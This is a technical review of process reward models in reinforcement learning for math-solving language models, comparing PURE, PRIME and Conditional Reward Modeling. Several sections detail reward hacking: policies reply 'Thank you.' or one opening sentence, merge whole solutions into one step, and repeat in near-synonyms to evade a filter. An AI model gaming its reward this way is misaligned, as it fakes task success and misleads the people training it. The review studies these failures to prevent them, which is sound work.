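The AMC23 score of 82.5 appears to have been lucky, judging by the training logs. That run had known answers for 800 of its 8,000 problems. The score was 72.5 with all 8,000 answers, 65.0 with only 80, and 67.5 with 8,000 answers and ten times as many problems. The team concluded that more data or more answers don't always help, but chance variation on AMC23's 40 problems could produce the same pattern. The paper also reports each run's best saved checkpoint, which favours runs whose scores fluctuate.

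In *Logs of PURE*, sum-form training was also stable when all 8,000 problems had known answers. It averaged 51.2, slightly above min-form's 50.9, so in these experiments min-form had an advantage only when known answers were scarce. By contrast, the policy that Gao and colleagues trained on a sum collapsed even though every problem had a verifiable reward. Their PRM gave even empty steps a positive score, whereas Cheng's gave wrong steps negative ones. That may explain the different outcomes, but the two experiments also used different models and algorithms.

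The evidence for T = 0.1 is weak. Cheng and colleagues compared three temperatures on Qwen2.5-7B, using both PRM scores and verifiable rewards, and reported averages of 42.8 for T = 0.01, 45.6 for T = 0.1 and 42.8 for T = 1. But all five benchmark scores for T = 0.1 match those of the PRM-only run in the main results, where combining the two rewards scores 47.6. The T = 0.1 scores therefore probably come from a different kind of run than the other two.

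The result for T = 1 makes it unclear how much the minimum itself contributes. In the worked example, the first step's return at T = 1 is −0.14, roughly halfway between the average score (0.28) and the lowest (−0.70), yet training at this temperature still improved the model from 38.6 to 42.8. Keeping the return within the range of a single step score may matter as much as focusing on the worst step. A run with the plain average under the same conditions would separate the two explanations.

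### Later comparisons

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the reward log(1 − h), tested it against PURE on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Averaged over their six benchmarks, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Process reward | Without verifiable rewards | With verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.7 |
| Sum of ordinary PRM scores | 36.9 | – |
| Min-form (PURE) | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| Sum of log(1 − h) | 48.5 | 49.7 |

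Min-form again beat the ordinary sum by a clear margin, and with verifiable rewards it beat verifiable rewards alone. It scored 70.0 on AMC23 both with and without verifiable rewards, well short of 82.5. The best results came from a sum in which no step's reward can exceed zero, so adding up step rewards can work. The size of that method's lead over min-form is less certain, because the two also use different reward models, and nearly half of the gap without verifiable rewards comes from five problems on AIME24.

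*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, a paper from the Swiss university EPFL, reran PURE's code with three random seeds per setting. It replaced the PRM with two of its own, both built on a 14-billion-parameter model. One learned from the human labels in PRM800K, and the other learned without labels, from the probabilities that a language model assigned to each step being right or wrong. The paper evaluated the last usable checkpoint of each run, not the best one.

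Combining the human-labelled PRM with verifiable rewards on a tenth of the problems gave mixed results. On MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, the combination averaged 46.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 43.2 for verifiable rewards alone, and 47.2 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 47.7. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave PURE's best result, training broke down too early to produce a score.

The PRM trained without labels did better, although it was worse at finding errors on ProcessBench than Cheng's PRM. Used alone with min-form, it beat verifiable rewards on all three models:

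- 54.3 against 52.6 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B,
- 48.6 against 47.7 on Qwen2.5-7B,
- 47.3 against 43.2 on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

Adding verifiable rewards on a tenth of the problems lowered each of these averages by less than half a point, so these results did not reproduce the benefit Cheng and colleagues found from combining the two rewards.

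## How a policy can score well on the minimum without solving the problem

A solution has a high minimum if none of its steps scores badly. This is a weaker requirement than solving the problem, because a reply that attempts nothing also has no bad steps. If the policy answers the pen problem with only the sentence "Let's solve this step by step," a PRM that judges correctness might well give it 0.98, because the sentence isn't wrong.

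| Reply to the pen problem | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solution | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Flawed solution | 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| "Let's solve this step by step." | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The empty reply ranks last under the sum but first under the minimum. Adding a step can never raise the exact minimum, and lowers it if the step scores below all the others. If each step of a real attempt independently has a 95% chance of avoiding a low score, a ten-step solution has only about a 60% chance of avoiding one. The sum encouraged the policy to add steps, but the minimum encourages it to leave out any step that might score low, including the steps that solve the problem.

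The PRM can't correct for this because it scores each step using only the problem and the text so far. When it scores an opening sentence, it has no information about whether a solution follows.

### Empty replies

Cheng and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained with min-form and PRM scores alone. At about step 270, the verifiable reward, which they logged but did not use, fell sharply while the process reward rose. The policy had started to answer mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The same thing happened in every run that relied on the PRM alone. They call it inevitable with current PRMs and say that min-form only delays it.

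"Inevitable" is a little strong for "Thank you.", since a PRM could learn from labelled examples to give that opening a low score. The word fits "Let's solve this step by step" better, because many good solutions open that way. A PRM that scores each step using only the text up to that point can't penalize the sentence without penalizing those solutions too.

The team saved the policy every 50 steps and reported the best saved version, so the 49.3% average for PRM scores alone almost certainly comes from a version saved at step 250 or earlier. Choosing that version required known answers, since anyone who looked only at the process reward would have seen it rise and continued training.

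### A whole solution in one step

Another failure came from a baseline that Cheng and colleagues tried. It takes the average reward per step in the other solutions to the same problem and subtracts it once for every remaining step. Suppose the other solutions each total 0.8 over four steps, which makes the baseline 0.2. A one-step solution that also totals 0.8 gets an advantage of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the same text is split into eight steps with the same total, its first step gets 0.8 − 8 × 0.2 = −0.8. The per-step baseline plays the role of the constant c from the discussion of summed scores.

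The PRM splits text into steps at blank lines, so the policy could reduce its number of steps without writing less. It stopped leaving blank lines and, according to *Logs of PURE*, ended up with one very long step per answer.

In the paper's example, a triangle has PQ = QR = 34 and PR = 32, and the task is to find the length of the median from Q. The policy placed Q at the origin and R at (32, 0), which makes QR 32 instead of 34, and arrived at √545, or about 23.3, instead of the correct answer, 30. It wrote the whole solution as one step, so the PRM gave only one score and taking the minimum had no effect. If the policy had used separate steps, the PRM could have given the misplaced point its own low score.

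The team fixed this with the baseline described earlier, which works per token and divides by the maximum solution length, so the number of steps does not affect it.

### Repetition that the answer checker accepts

Checking final answers against known ones doesn't prevent every failure. In one run on Qwen2.5-7B, Cheng and colleagues combined verifiable rewards with doubled process rewards, and training collapsed at step 365. Until step 360, wrong solutions were longer and more repetitive than right ones, which did no harm. At step 361, long and highly repetitive solutions with correct final answers began to appear, some of them cut off at the length limit. The answer checker compares only the final answer, so these solutions also earned the full verifiable reward. The policy was updated once per training step, so the collapse took at most five updates.

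The team tried withholding the verifiable reward from such repetitive solutions, which they identified by looking for long stretches of text that recur word for word. This helped little, because the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which this measure doesn't detect. The PRM didn't detect them either, which the team attributes to the absence of such text in its training data.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the repetitive "correct" solutions caused the collapse. The timing supports this conclusion, but the repair failed, which leaves some doubt. The doubled process rewards may have contributed.

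### Full reward and no correct answers

Training on the minimum failed much faster in *Reward Under Attack* (2026). Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the AIME 2024 competition with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each solution's reward with those of other solutions to the same problem. The only reward was the lowest step score from the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. By then, the policy gave the same reply to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

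In early 2025, this PRM was among the best open models at finding errors, but even one that caught every error would have done no better here, because the sentence contains none.

In a second run, Tiwari and colleagues used Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, which estimates the chance of success at each step, and took its score for the last step as the reward. The reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. The policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions.

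To find out how much of the gain came from style, the team rephrased the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on wording. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but accuracy on the training problems was near zero, so this part of the gain can't have had much to do with solving them.

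These are small experiments, with a weak policy, few problems and no verifiable reward. The policy could solve almost none of the problems, so nearly every real attempt risked a low minimum. Cheng's policies were mostly larger and worked on easier problems, which may be why they lasted until step 270. Tiwari and colleagues also applied the minimum to the whole response, without PURE's step-level returns. That difference may have affected how the policy arrived at its one-sentence response, but not the reward for that response, since the min-form return of a single step is its score. The two runs can't show whether the minimum or the last score is safer, because the PRMs also differ in size and training.

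### Known answers for some of the problems

The simplest remedy is to check the final answer where possible. Cheng and colleagues did this for a randomly chosen tenth of their problems, and Cheng, Li and colleagues report that training then stayed stable for 500 steps. When only 80 of the 8,000 problems had answers to check against, the average in *Logs of PURE* was 48.3, slightly below the 49.3 from training on PRM scores alone.

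Using verifiable rewards on a tenth of the problems weakens the incentive to write nothing but doesn't necessarily remove it. Suppose an empty reply has a minimum of 0.98, while a real attempt has an average minimum of 0.7 and gets the right answer 80% of the time. The verifiable reward adds an average of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 to the attempt, for a total of 0.78. The empty reply would score higher as long as fewer than 35% of the problems had known answers. If a tenth was enough in the team's runs, either real attempts scored closer to empty replies than in this example or the runs ended before the policy discovered that empty replies get a higher reward.

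The mixture has also failed outright, in the EPFL team's rerun on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### PRMs that write out a judgement

Cheng and colleagues suggest, as future work, PRMs that reason in words before they score, since a language model can recognize an empty or repetitive reply. This should help only if the judge is given the whole reply, because a judge given just the first sentence has the same problem as any other PRM. Fan and colleagues' TIPS ends with a verdict on the whole solution, which ought to catch a missing answer.

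The PRM that Rahman and colleagues used in training also wrote out its judgements, and it prevented neither needless steps nor one-step solutions.

The other available comparison uses best-of-8 selection, where the policy cannot learn an exploit. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the reward log(1 − h), tested two PRMs of this type, R-PRM and GenPRM, on MATH-500. The two PRMs reached 49.8% and 50.8%, compared with 54.2% for an ordinary PRM on solutions from the same model.

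### Updating the PRM during training

A PRM that never changes keeps its blind spots, and the policy has the whole of training to find them. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, update the PRM after every batch of solutions. Their method, PRIME, makes two copies of the starting policy. One stays fixed as a reference and the other becomes the PRM. The score of token t is

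rₜ = β × log(pₜ ÷ qₜ),

where pₜ is the probability that the PRM copy gives to this token after the preceding text, qₜ is the probability from the reference copy, and β sets the scale. At first the copies agree and every score is 0. An answer checker then grades each batch, and training adjusts the PRM so that its token scores add up to a high total for right solutions and a low total for wrong ones. Nobody has to label steps. If the policy hits on a worthless reply that the PRM overrates, the checker marks it wrong and the next update should lower its score.

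Cui and colleagues tested whether updating the PRM matters by starting two runs from the same pretrained PRM and freezing it in one. The frozen PRM was initially accurate but became steadily worse at telling the policy's right solutions from its wrong ones. The updated PRM became better, and so did the policy trained with it. Both runs included verifiable rewards, so the difference comes from the updating. A fresh copy of the policy worked even better as the starting PRM than the pretrained one, perhaps because that PRM learned only from the policy's own solutions.

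After 240 training steps, PRIME averaged 41.0 on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9 for verifiable rewards alone. Each step took 28% longer, but PRIME needed 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward, so it reached that reward in about half the time.

PRIME needs a checker for every problem, so it can't replace known answers. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adds that it works only with right-or-wrong outcomes, although Cui and colleagues themselves used the fraction of tests passed as the reward for code. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) identifies a mismatch in PRMs of this kind. They are trained to fit the total for a complete solution, but the policy learns from scores partway through, which have no labels. In Zhang's comparison, PRIME averaged 44.5 over six benchmarks, compared with 43.7 for verifiable rewards alone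 and 46.7 for min-form with verifiable rewards.

### Tying step scores to the final answer

Zhang and colleagues call their approach Conditional Reward Modeling. Each step's reward is log(1 − h), where h is the estimated risk that the step goes wrong. These rewards add up to log S, where S is the estimated probability that the final answer is right. Training raises S for solutions with the right answer and lowers it for solutions with a wrong one. For wrong solutions, it also teaches the model to place the first error at the labelled step. An ordinary PRM learns each step label separately, without linking it to the final answer.

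The paper justifies the reward with a theorem on potential-based shaping, which says that adding the change in some measure of progress, here log S, to each step's reward leaves the best policy unchanged. But when Zhang and colleagues train without verifiable rewards, there is no original reward whose best policy the theorem could preserve. The policy maximizes only the model's own estimate of its success. Skywork's PRM also estimates success, and Tiwari's policy learned to exploit it. The formula also doesn't exclude empty replies. If the model assigns "Thank you." an h near 0, the total is near 0, which is the highest possible.

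The evidence for the method therefore comes from the experiments, which are encouraging. Even without verifiable rewards, training with log(1 − h) avoided the repetition and loss of accuracy that ordinary PRM scores had caused.

Small changes to the formula made it fail. The team tried the logarithm of an ordinary PRM's score, the logarithm of the score from PQM (a PRM that learns to rank steps), and 1 − h without the logarithm. In all three cases the solutions became drastically shorter, and accuracy on MATH-500 was 71.4%, compared with 77.8% for the full method. The first of these rewards can never be positive, so it gives the policy no reason to add unnecessary steps, but it evidently lets the policy score better by writing too few. The result for 1 − h is harder to explain, because adding up positive rewards should favour more steps.

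All the policies in these tests started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some of the scores are noisy. For example, adding verifiable rewards to the method lowered its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 43.3% to 33.3%, a difference of only three problems.

### DeepSeek's objections

DeepSeek tried and abandoned PRMs before Cheng and colleagues proposed min-form. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes the reasons given in the company's report on its R1 model. DeepSeek found no clear way to divide general reasoning into small steps or to tell whether a given step is right. It also said that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and requires a pipeline for retraining the reward model. For R1-Zero, the first version, DeepSeek used rules that check the answer and the format. The final 671-billion-parameter model scored 97.3% on MATH-500 and 79.8% on AIME 2024, according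 to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), so strong results don't depend on PRMs.

The objection about defining steps has held up well. The policy that stopped writing blank lines is a direct example, since it changed where its steps began and ended to increase its reward. PRIME avoids this problem by scoring tokens instead of steps. PRMs now judge steps considerably better, though they still miss many errors in olympiad proofs. Better judgement also doesn't help when a reply makes no claims.

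Hacking occurred in every PRM-only run by Cheng and colleagues and in both of Tiwari's. Conditional Reward Modeling is the main counterexample, but its evidence comes from a single base model. PRMs have a better record when they supplement verifiable rewards. PURE, PRIME and Conditional Reward Modeling each beat verifiable rewards alone in their developers' tests, and with PRIME, retraining the PRM takes few resources wherever a checker exists. DeepSeek's verdict therefore seems right for a frozen PRM used as the only reward in a long run, but too sweeping for a PRM used alongside verifiable rewards. However, the policies in these tests had at most about 7 billion parameters, and DeepSeek was training a model nearly a hundred times that size.
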